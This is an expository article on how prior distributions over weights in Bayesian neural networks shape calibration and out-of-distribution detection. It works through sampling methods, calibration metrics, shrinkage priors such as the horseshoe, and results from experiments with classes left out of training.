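# How prior distributions on weights affect calibration and out-of-distribution detection in Bayesian neural networks

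## Bayesian neural networks, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of one fitted value for each. The designer chooses a prior distribution before seeing any data, and training updates it to a posterior. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. Its main appeal is better information about uncertainty. Ordinary classifiers often give high probability to wrong answers, and they can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A BNN may reduce both problems, and how much it does depends partly on the prior.

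### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior and $p(D \mid w)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The denominator $p(D)$, the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A setting of the weights has high posterior density when it fits the data well and its prior density is not too low.

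To classify a new input $x$, a BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice it averages over $S$ samples from the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)})$$

The result is the predictive probability of class $y$. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and toads, and five posterior samples of its weights give these probabilities, in that order:

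| Posterior sample | Clear photo of a cat | Photo of a kettle | Blurred photo of an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
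| Average | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |

Any single sample would have labelled the kettle with 90% confidence. Averaging the samples lowers the top probability to 39% because they assign different labels.

The blurred animal gets the same predictive probabilities as the kettle, but here all five samples agree that the picture could show several things. Statisticians call this ambiguity in the labels aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data will not remove it. The disagreement over the kettle is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. A common way to separate the two is with entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual samples plus the mutual information between label and weights, which measures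 disagreement. The total is 1.54 bits for both images, but disagreement accounts for 0.97 bits of the kettle's total and none of the blurred animal's.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and splits the variance of each class probability instead. For the kettle, the label "cat" then has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.17 comes from disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that either kind of split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

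Bayes' rule does not guarantee that posterior samples will make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give the counterexample of a model with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, all posterior samples make the same predictions everywhere, including far from the data.

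### Obtaining the posterior

Computing $p(D)$ exactly requires averaging over every possible setting of the weights, which is feasible only for the simplest networks, so the usual methods all avoid doing it.

Metropolis-Hastings sampling is a random walk through the space of weights. At each step the algorithm proposes a small random change and computes the prior times the likelihood before and after it. It accepts the change if this product rises. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old, in which $p(D)$ cancels. After enough steps, the visited weights form a sample from the posterior. The method is simple but slow, since most random changes to a large network make the fit worse. Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, ran 100 million steps for networks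 whose hidden layers had about 20 nodes at most.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes better proposals by using the gradient, the direction in which the posterior density rises fastest. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and accepts or rejects the end point. The ball can travel a long way and still land on plausible weights. Each step along the path requires a pass through the whole training set, so HMC takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the gold standard for checking faster approximations, which often differ from it substantially.

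Stochastic-gradient sampling estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples. In its best-known form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each training update also adds a measured amount of random noise, so the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one point. Such samplers normally skip the accept-or-reject step, so they draw from a slightly wrong distribution. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who advocate sampling, argue in *Position* that this error usually matters less than a bad starting point or too few samples. They also argue that sampling now takes about as long as the training run before it. The largest fully sampled network they list has 73 million weights.

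Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, most often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts the means and standard deviations until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of values to train, but drawing samples afterwards is easy, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) averages 100 of them. These simple distributions are too rigid to match the posterior of a large network, which has many separate peaks. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the common variational fits concentrate around one peak, so they understate the uncertainty about the weights.

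### Calibration

The confidence of a prediction is the probability the model assigns to its top class. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, and gets 80 right. Formally, with predicted class $\hat{Y}$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$.

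A finite test set cannot check every value of $p$, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads with five equal bins, two of which stay empty:

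| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.062 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. This value depends heavily on the choice of bins, and with ten bins the same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.176. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the binned estimate as biased and says it tends to overstate the true error. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

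A good negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to achieve this way. NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and lower is better. For Pavlovic's nine predictions it is 1.30, using natural logarithms. The three wrong predictions, which gave the true label probabilities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, account for more than four fifths of the total. A classifier that always gave each class a probability of one third would score 1.10, so by this measure the nine predictions are worse than an even guess, although six of them are correct. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that, in expectation, NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. NLL therefore depends on both accuracy and calibration, and we cannot tell from a change in NLL alone which of the two has changed.

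### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning point out that no universal mathematical definition exists, so researchers have to choose one for each experiment. They commonly leave some classes out of training and then test the trained network on them, or test it on images from a different dataset.

The simplest detector applies a threshold to the network's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established this as the standard baseline. Silvestro and Andermann set the threshold at 0.95 and counted two things. Their true positive rate is the share of known-class inputs that the network classifies correctly with support above the threshold. Their false positive rate on unseen classes is the share of inputs from left-out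 classes that it assigns to some known class with the same support. (Elsewhere in the detection literature, a true positive need only fall on the right side of the threshold, whatever its label.)

For example, four familiar inputs, all correctly classified, might have confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.70, while four OOD inputs have confidences of 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.95, the true positive rate is 2/4 and the false positive rate is 1/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises these rates to 3/4 and 2/4.

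AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the OOD input has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be good even when the confidences are far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. A threshold set without seeing such noise could have let much of it through.

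### Calibrated on known classes, wrong on new ones

Calibration describes predictions on data like the training data, so a classifier can be well calibrated and still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, a hypothetical classifier of cats and dogs is tested on 1,000 photographs. On the 500 sharp ones, its confidence is 0.99 and it gets 495 right. On the 500 blurred ones, its confidence is 0.70 and it gets 350 right. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so the ECE is zero. If the features it uses to tell dogs from cats also respond strongly to wings, it could label every photograph of an airplane "dog" with confidence 0.99. A confidence threshold of 0.95 then accepts every airplane as familiar, which is a false positive rate of 100%. The classifier is as confident about the airplanes as about the sharp photographs and more confident than about the blurred ones, so the AUROC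 is 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that errors of this kind are built into the task, because a classifier learns what separates its own classes and is not trained to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Their claim is a strong one, given that plain confidence reached AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.99 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests on digits. However, many of those OOD images looked nothing like the training data, which made them easier to detect than new classes that resemble old ones.

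Experiments with temperature scaling also show that calibration can improve with little change in OOD detection. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data, which makes all its predictions more or less confident. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that this generally improved calibration but had no strong effect on OOD detection. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) found that it improved detection by at most 1%. A prior that improves ECE may therefore not improve detection of unseen classes, so experiments have to measure both.

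### Why the usual prior is normal

The likelihood constrains a network's output only loosely away from the training data, so the output there depends more on the prior and the architecture. But it is difficult to choose the prior on principle. In a medical regression, a coefficient might be the effect of a drug dose on blood pressure, and a doctor could say which values are plausible. A weight between two hidden nodes has no such meaning, because its effect depends on all the other weights. Swapping two hidden nodes along with their connections changes many individual weights without changing the network's output. Silvestro and Andermann observe that knowledge about wines or viruses does not translate into a belief about any one weight.

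Most researchers default to an independent normal prior on each weight, centred on zero and often with the same standard deviation throughout the network. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *BNNpriors*, attribute this prior's popularity to its simplicity and computational convenience, and argue that it does not reflect anyone's real beliefs and can hurt performance. Sommer and Rügamer defend it, pointing to recent BNNs that achieve state-of-the-art results with simple normal priors and to signs that such priors usefully restrain networks with far more weights than the data require.

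After choosing the prior's shape, the designer has to pick its scale, or how widely it spreads the weights around zero. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *probly* uses a standard deviation of 0.5, while Silvestro and Andermann used 1 for their normal prior.

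## How four priors pull a weight towards zero

Silvestro and Andermann compared the normal prior with uniform, Laplace and Cauchy priors. All four are symmetric around zero, but they differ in how strongly they shrink weights and which weights they shrink most.

| Prior | Density $p(w)$ | Density at 0 divided by density at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, U(−5, 5) | $\frac{1}{10}$ for $\lvert w\rvert \le 5$, otherwise 0 | 1 |
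| Normal, N(0, 1) | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-w^2/2}$ | 2,981 |
| Laplace(0, 1) | $\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-\lvert w\rvert}$ | 55 |
| Cauchy(0, 1), cut off at 5 | $\frac{0.364}{1+w^2}$ for $\lvert w\rvert \le 5$, otherwise 0 | 17 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. For the posterior density to be higher at $w = 4$ than at zero, the likelihood at $w = 4$ must be about 3,000 times higher than at zero under the normal prior, but only 17 times higher under the Cauchy prior. The Laplace and Cauchy priors are heavy-tailed, meaning they give large weights more probability than a normal distribution does.

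The uniform prior needs bounds because a flat density over all numbers would have an infinite total. The Cauchy prior does not need bounds, but Silvestro and Andermann cut it off at 5 because their sampler then converged better, and they found no noticeable difference in accuracy. The cut removes 12.6% of the distribution's probability, so the constant in the density is 0.364 instead of $1/\pi$ (0.318) to bring the total back to 1.

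### The slope of the log density

Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

$$\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) + \text{constant}$$

The posterior mode is the value of $w$ with the highest posterior density. At a smooth peak, the slopes of the log likelihood and the log prior cancel. The prior's contribution to this balance is its pull towards zero:

$$\text{pull}(w) = -\frac{d}{dw}\log p(w)$$

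| Prior | $\log p(w)$ without constants | Pull | At $w = 0.1$ | At $w = 1$ | At $w = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | $-w^2/2$ | $w$ | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Laplace | $-\lvert w\rvert$ | sign of $w$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy | $-\log(1+w^2)$ | $2w/(1+w^2)$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0.47 |

The uniform prior has no pull inside its bounds, so the posterior there has the same shape as the likelihood. The other three priors pull equally hard at $w = 1$. The Laplace pulls hardest on smaller weights and the normal on larger ones. The Cauchy's pull peaks at 1 and then fades, so it has almost no effect on a very large weight until the weight reaches the cut at 5.

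### One weight with an uncertain estimate

Suppose that the data alone give an estimate $m$ for one weight, with a standard error of 0.5. The likelihood then has the shape of a normal curve centred on $m$ with standard deviation 0.5, and the slope of its logarithm is $(m - w)/0.5^2 = 4(m - w)$. Setting this equal to the pull gives the posterior mode:

$$w = m - \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{pull}(w)$$

| Prior | Mode for $m = 0.2$ | Mode for $m = 0.5$ | Mode for $m = 4$ |
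|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Normal | 0.16 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| Laplace | 0 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Cauchy | 0.13 | 0.35 | 3.88 |

The normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, here a fifth. This changes a small weight only slightly but takes 0.80 off a weight of 4. The Laplace prior subtracts the same amount, 0.25, from every estimate larger than 0.25. For smaller estimates the posterior mode is exactly zero, because the prior's log density has a sharp corner at zero and the likelihood is not steep enough to move the peak away.

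The Cauchy prior reduces the estimate of 0.5 by 31% (0.15) and the estimate of 4 by 3% (0.12). Silvestro and Andermann describe this prior as shrinking values close to zero more strongly, which is true of the relative reductions, but the absolute reductions are similar.

More data would weaken all of these effects by reducing the standard error $s$. The mode is $m - s^2\,\text{pull}(w)$, so with $s = 0.1$ the Laplace prior would subtract 0.01 instead of 0.25. If the data do not determine a weight, its posterior depends almost entirely on the prior.

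The example holds all other weights fixed. In a real network the best value of one weight depends on the others, and the likelihood can have many peaks, so a weight may move much more or less than these formulas predict.

### Weight decay and the lasso

Ordinary training minimises a loss, usually the negative log likelihood of the training labels. Adding the negative log prior to this loss makes its minimum the posterior mode. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) uses this correspondence to compare penalties from classical statistics with Bayesian priors. A normal prior corresponds to a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, and a Laplace prior to a penalty on their absolute values, as in the lasso.

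In neural networks, the squared penalty is usually called weight decay. For N(0, 1), the penalty is $w^2/2$ and its slope is $w$, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta$, in addition to the change from the data loss. The lasso penalty instead moves the weight towards zero by a fixed $\eta$ at each step. Most training code averages the loss over the $n$ training examples, so the penalty must be divided by $n$ too. With 1,000 examples, the N(0, 1) prior then corresponds to multiplying each weight by $1 - \eta/1000$ at each step.

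The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero because its estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior. A BNN averages over the whole posterior, which is a continuous density under this prior, so the probability of drawing exactly zero is nil. For the estimate of 0.2 above, the density peaks at zero, but only about 20% of the posterior probability lies within 0.1 of zero. The posterior mean is 0.14, close to the 0.16 under the normal prior, so the two priors differ much less after averaging than they do at the mode.

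*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) proves that this gap can be large in a simple model with one noisy observation of each of $n$ coefficients, only $s$ of which are non-zero. At the usual penalty strength, the lasso estimate lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{s \log n}$ of the true coefficients, but the full posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ of them. For 10,000 coefficients of which 10 are non-zero, these distances are about 10 and 33, ignoring constants.

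A single Laplace scale has to be narrow enough to shrink the zero coefficients and wide enough to allow the nonzero ones. The posterior mode avoids this conflict because the prior has a sharp corner at zero, but posterior samples do not. The theorem concerns a linear model whose prior narrows as $n$ grows, so it does not directly describe a small network with a fixed Laplace(0, 1) prior. But it does show that the lasso's success is not evidence that a Laplace prior gives good uncertainty estimates.

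### The four priors also differ in spread

The uniform prior has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{12} = 2.89$, the normal of 1 and the Laplace of $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$. For the Cauchy cut off at 5, the variance is

$$\frac{\int_{-5}^{5} \frac{w^2}{1+w^2}\,dw}{\int_{-5}^{5} \frac{1}{1+w^2}\,dw} = \frac{5}{\arctan 5} - 1 \approx 2.64,$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 1.62. Without the cut the variance would be infinite.

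| Prior | Standard deviation | Probability of a weight between −1 and 1 | Probability of a weight beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.89 | 20% | 40% |
| Normal | 1 | 68% | 0.3% |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 63% | 5% |
| Cauchy, cut off at 5 | 1.62 | 57% | 9% |

These four priors therefore differ in both width and shape. A normal prior with the uniform's standard deviation of 2.89 would have a pull of $w/8.33$ and would shrink the estimate of 4 only to 3.88, the same value as under the Cauchy prior. So if a network with a Cauchy prior performs better than one with N(0, 1), a wider normal prior might have done equally well.

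Giving all the priors the same standard deviation would separate shape from scale for the normal and Laplace. A Laplace prior with standard deviation 1 has a constant pull of 1.41 instead of 1. Matching standard deviations is less useful for the Cauchy, because its standard deviation depends heavily on the cut. Moving the cut from 5 to 50 would raise the standard deviation from 1.62 to 5.59 but leave the pull on every weight below 5 unchanged.

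### Scale mixtures

Heavy-tailed priors can also be described as scale mixtures of normals, in which a variance $v$ is drawn at random and the weight is then drawn from $N(0, v)$. This description has led to many newer priors. *Sparsity-Promoting Bayesian Dynamic Linear Models* (2012) cites the standard result that the Laplace distribution is a scale mixture of normals. For Laplace(0, 1), $v$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. The untruncated Cauchy is also a scale mixture, with $v = 1/z^2$ for a standard normal $z$.

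This description explains why the pull fades for large weights. If $v$ were known, the pull would be $w/v$, a constant proportion of the weight. When $v$ is unknown, differentiating the mixture gives

$$\text{pull}(w) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{v} \,\Big|\, w\right],$$

where the average is over the variances that could have produced this weight. A large weight is evidence of a large variance, and a large variance means a weak pull. Under the Cauchy, the average of $1/v$ is 1.98 for a weight of 0.1 but only 0.12 for a weight of 4.

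The Student-t distribution, which the software library of Fortuin and colleagues also offers, covers the range between the Cauchy and the normal. Its pull is $(\nu+1)w/(\nu+w^2)$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. At $w = 4$, the pull is 0.47 for $\nu = 1$, which is the Cauchy, and 0.84 for $\nu = 3$. It approaches the normal's 4 as $\nu$ grows.

### The horseshoe prior

The horseshoe prior gives each weight its own random scale and adds one scale that all the weights share:

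$$w_j \sim N(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^+(0,1), \qquad \tau \sim C^+(0,\tau_0)$$

Here $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy, a Cauchy distribution restricted to positive values. A small global scale $\tau$ pulls all weights towards zero, while a large local scale $\lambda_j$ lets weight $j$ stay far from zero.

In the one-weight example with standard error 0.5, the posterior mean for given scales is $(1-\kappa)m$, where

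$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + 4\tau^2\lambda^2}$$

is the shrinkage factor. With $\tau = 1$, a local scale of 1 gives $\kappa = 0.2$, the same fifth that N(0, 1) removed. A local scale of 0.1 removes 96% of the estimate, and a local scale of 10 removes 0.2%.

Bhadra and colleagues explain that the horseshoe prior is named for the shape of its density for $\kappa$. When $\tau$ equals the standard error, this density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$, which is U-shaped. About 41% of the probability lies below 0.1 or above 0.9, so under this prior many weights are likely to be either nearly untouched or almost completely shrunk. Under the Laplace prior, the density of $\kappa$ peaks near one quarter and declines towards both ends. Bhadra and colleagues argue that the Laplace prior is therefore poor at both adapting to many zeros and preserving large values.

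The horseshoe and Cauchy densities both fall as $1/w^2$ in the tails, but the horseshoe density rises without limit at zero, where the Cauchy has a rounded top. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) reports that the zero coefficients have more sharply peaked posteriors under a regularised horseshoe prior than under a Laplace prior, so posterior samples are closer to sparse.

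Priors with global and local scales still produce no exact zeros. Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026) point out that these priors leave a non-negligible probability on small non-zero values. Their paper, *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, changes the updating rule so that it treats the local scales almost as quantities to optimise. The posterior for an irrelevant weight then concentrates sharply near zero, so a BNN can prune its own redundant nodes.

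The horseshoe's weak pull on large values can also be a problem. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, give the example of logistic regression on classes that a boundary separates perfectly. Larger weights then always raise the likelihood, because they push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The data set no upper limit on the weights, so a prior that barely restrains large values permits extreme confidence. The regularised horseshoe replaces the variance $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$ with a smaller one, $v_j$, given by

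$$\frac{1}{v_j} = \frac{1}{\tau^2\lambda_j^2} + \frac{1}{c^2},$$

which keeps $v_j$ below $c^2$. Small weights feel almost the same pull as before, while the largest behave as if they had a normal prior with variance $c^2$.

Researchers have adapted the horseshoe to neural networks in several ways. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017) uses one local scale for all the weights that enter a node, so that the prior can switch off the whole node. *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (2019) describes a version with a separate global scale for each layer. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) places a horseshoe on every weight and bias of a network that generates data.

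Theory also supports heavy tails in general. In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, Castillo and Egels (2024) proved that when a network learns an unknown function from noisy observations, suitably scaled heavy-tailed priors let the posterior approach the true function at close to the best possible rate as data accumulate. The designer does not need to know how smooth the function is or how many inputs it depends on. Most of the results use a modified posterior that gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. Castillo and Egels average the error over inputs from the training distribution, so the theorems give no guarantee about unfamiliar inputs.

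### A variance budget for each node

The local scales of an ordinary horseshoe are independent, so a large scale for one weight does not make the others smaller. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the weights entering a node compete. For the weight from input $k$ to node $j$, their prior is

$$w_{jk} \sim N(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2\xi_{jk}), \qquad (\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$$

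The Dirichlet distribution produces random positive shares that add up to 1. For each node $j$, the shares $\xi_{jk}$ divide a total variance of $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$ among the node's $p$ incoming weights.

For example, if a node has four inputs and a budget of 4, equal shares give each weight a variance of 1, the same as N(0, 1). With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, one weight has a standard deviation of 1.97 and the other three have 0.2. Small values of $\alpha$, such as the 0.1 used in the experiments, make such uneven shares common. As $\alpha$ grows, the shares become equal, and with a half-Cauchy distribution for $\lambda_j$ the prior becomes a horseshoe with one scale per node.

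Arnstad and colleagues tested two versions. The Dirichlet horseshoe draws $\lambda_j$ from a half-Cauchy, and the Dirichlet Student-t draws it from a half-Student-t with three degrees of freedom. They compared these with a normal prior and the regularised horseshoe. All the networks had one hidden layer of 16 nodes, and they drew samples using a form of HMC that sets the length of each path automatically. They based the typical size of the global scale on a guess that four inputs were relevant. A designer can often make such a guess even without an opinion about any individual weight.

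On a simulated regression task in which five of ten uncorrelated inputs mattered, the shrinkage priors helped most when data were scarce. With 100 training examples, the root-mean-square prediction error was 2.60 for the normal prior, 2.08 for the regularised horseshoe, 2.36 for the Dirichlet horseshoe and 1.89 for the Dirichlet Student-t. With 500 examples, all four errors were between 1.10 and 1.15.

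The Dirichlet horseshoe's clearest advantage was in pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero after training. On a dataset about the age of abalone shells, its error stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were gone. With the normal prior and the regularised horseshoe, error began to rise when 40 to 50% were gone. Each posterior sample was pruned separately.

Only the experiment on breast cancer diagnosis measured the calibration of a classifier. It also included an adversarial test, which made small changes to the inputs to try to alter the prediction. The last column gives the share of cases in which no such change altered the predicted label.

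| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.939 | 0.129 | 0.0267 | 0.583 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 0.965 | 0.101 | 0.0320 | 0.583 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 0.965 | 0.094 | 0.0305 | 0.627 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 0.965 | 0.100 | 0.0291 | 0.761 |

The normal prior had the worst accuracy and NLL but the best ECE. The test set contained only 114 cases, so the difference in accuracy is three cases. The ECE values differ by about half a percentage point, which is too little to rank the priors on calibration.

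The Dirichlet priors were also harder to sample. In the simulated task with 100 examples, the Dirichlet horseshoe produced 0.59 divergent steps per sample, compared with 0.004 for the normal prior. Divergent steps are a sign that the shape of the posterior is difficult for the sampler to handle. Arnstad and colleagues found that changes to the sampler improved such diagnostics without noticeably altering the predictions.

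None of the experiments tested OOD detection. The adversarial test is not a substitute, because a network does well on it by keeping its prediction when a familiar input changes slightly. To detect an unseen class, a network has to become less confident when the input is really different.

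## Four priors tested on classes left out of training

If a biologist gives a classifier trained on known influenza subtypes a sample of a new subtype, any confident label will be wrong. To study this problem, Silvestro and Andermann (2020) trained BNNs with uniform, normal, Laplace and Cauchy priors on some of the classes in each of four datasets and tested them on the others. The prior that gave the fewest false positives on unseen classes varied by dataset, and on three of the four datasets a different prior did best on the known classes.

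### Data, networks and baseline

The wine dataset contains chemical measurements of 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties. Silvestro and Andermann trained the networks on two varieties (59 and 71 wines) and used the third (48 wines) as the unseen class. The other datasets have more classes, so they could repeat the experiment ten times with different classes left out.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes in training | Classes left out | Repeats |
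|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Chemical measurements | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Influenza | Viruses labelled by subtype | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Synthetic | Simulated values from beta distributions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | Images of handwritten digits | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each BNN had two small hidden layers, 100 million Metropolis-Hastings steps of sampling and a confidence threshold of 0.95.

The baseline was Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a BNN with little compute. Dropout switches off randomly chosen nodes during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when making predictions, running each input through the network many times and treating disagreement between the passes as uncertainty. Silvestro and Andermann counted a dropout prediction as confident if more than 95% of the passes predicted the same class.

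### Results for each prior

In this table, a confident error is an input from a known class that received a wrong label with support above the threshold. All rates are shares of the inputs tested. Where a test was repeated, the rate is the average over its ten repeats.

| Dataset | Prior or method | Accuracy | True positive rate | Confident errors on known classes | False positive rate on unseen classes |
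|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.042 |
| | Normal | 1 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.063 |
| | Laplace | 1 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.042 |
| | Cauchy | 1 | 0.985 | 0 | 0.083 |
| | Dropout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| Influenza | Uniform | 1 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.014 |
| | Normal | 1 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.040 |
| | Laplace | 1 | 0.995 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| | Cauchy | 1 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.002 |
| | Dropout | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.332 |
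| Synthetic | Uniform | 0.863 | 0.598 | 0.022 | 0.228 |
| | Normal | 0.895 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.152 |
| | Laplace | 0.890 | 0.575 | 0.009 | 0.148 |
| | Cauchy | 0.883 | 0.564 | 0.010 | 0.133 |
| | Dropout | 0.856 | 0.681 | 0.061 | 0.626 |
| MNIST | Uniform | 0.914 | 0.535 | 0.003 | 0.098 |
| | Normal | 0.931 | 0.490 | below 0.001 | 0.047 |
| | Laplace | 0.924 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| | Cauchy | 0.923 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
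| | Dropout | 0.757 | 0.306 | 0.079 | 0.303 |

The wine and influenza classes were easy to tell apart, and every prior gave 100% accuracy. On the synthetic and MNIST data, the normal prior was the most accurate and the uniform prior the least. Ordinary networks without dropout reached 85.7% and 88.2% on these two datasets, lower than the BNNs with any of the four priors.

The threshold of 0.95 was strict for the harder datasets. On MNIST, the network with the normal prior labelled 93.1% of known digits correctly, but its confidence reached the threshold for only 49%. Its top label was right for more than 86% of the digits below the threshold.

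On unseen classes, the uniform and Laplace priors tied for the fewest false positives on wine. The Laplace prior had the fewest on influenza, the Cauchy prior had the fewest on the synthetic data, and the normal prior had the fewest on MNIST. Silvestro and Andermann concluded that no single prior is best and that users should test several on their own data.

A change of winner is weak evidence for this conclusion. If all four priors were equally good and the winner on each dataset were random, the same prior would win on all four datasets only once in 64 times. The sizes of some differences are more convincing. The uniform prior's false positive rate was at least 1.5 times that of any other prior on both the synthetic data and MNIST. On influenza, the normal prior's rate was 20 times the Cauchy's.

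The Laplace prior was the only one that never had the most false positives. Its average false positive rate over the four datasets was 6.3%, compared with 6.9% for the Cauchy, 7.6% for the normal and 9.6% for the uniform. These averages depend heavily on the synthetic data, where every prior had its highest rate, so the Laplace's small lead over the Cauchy means little.

### Known-class performance does not predict detection

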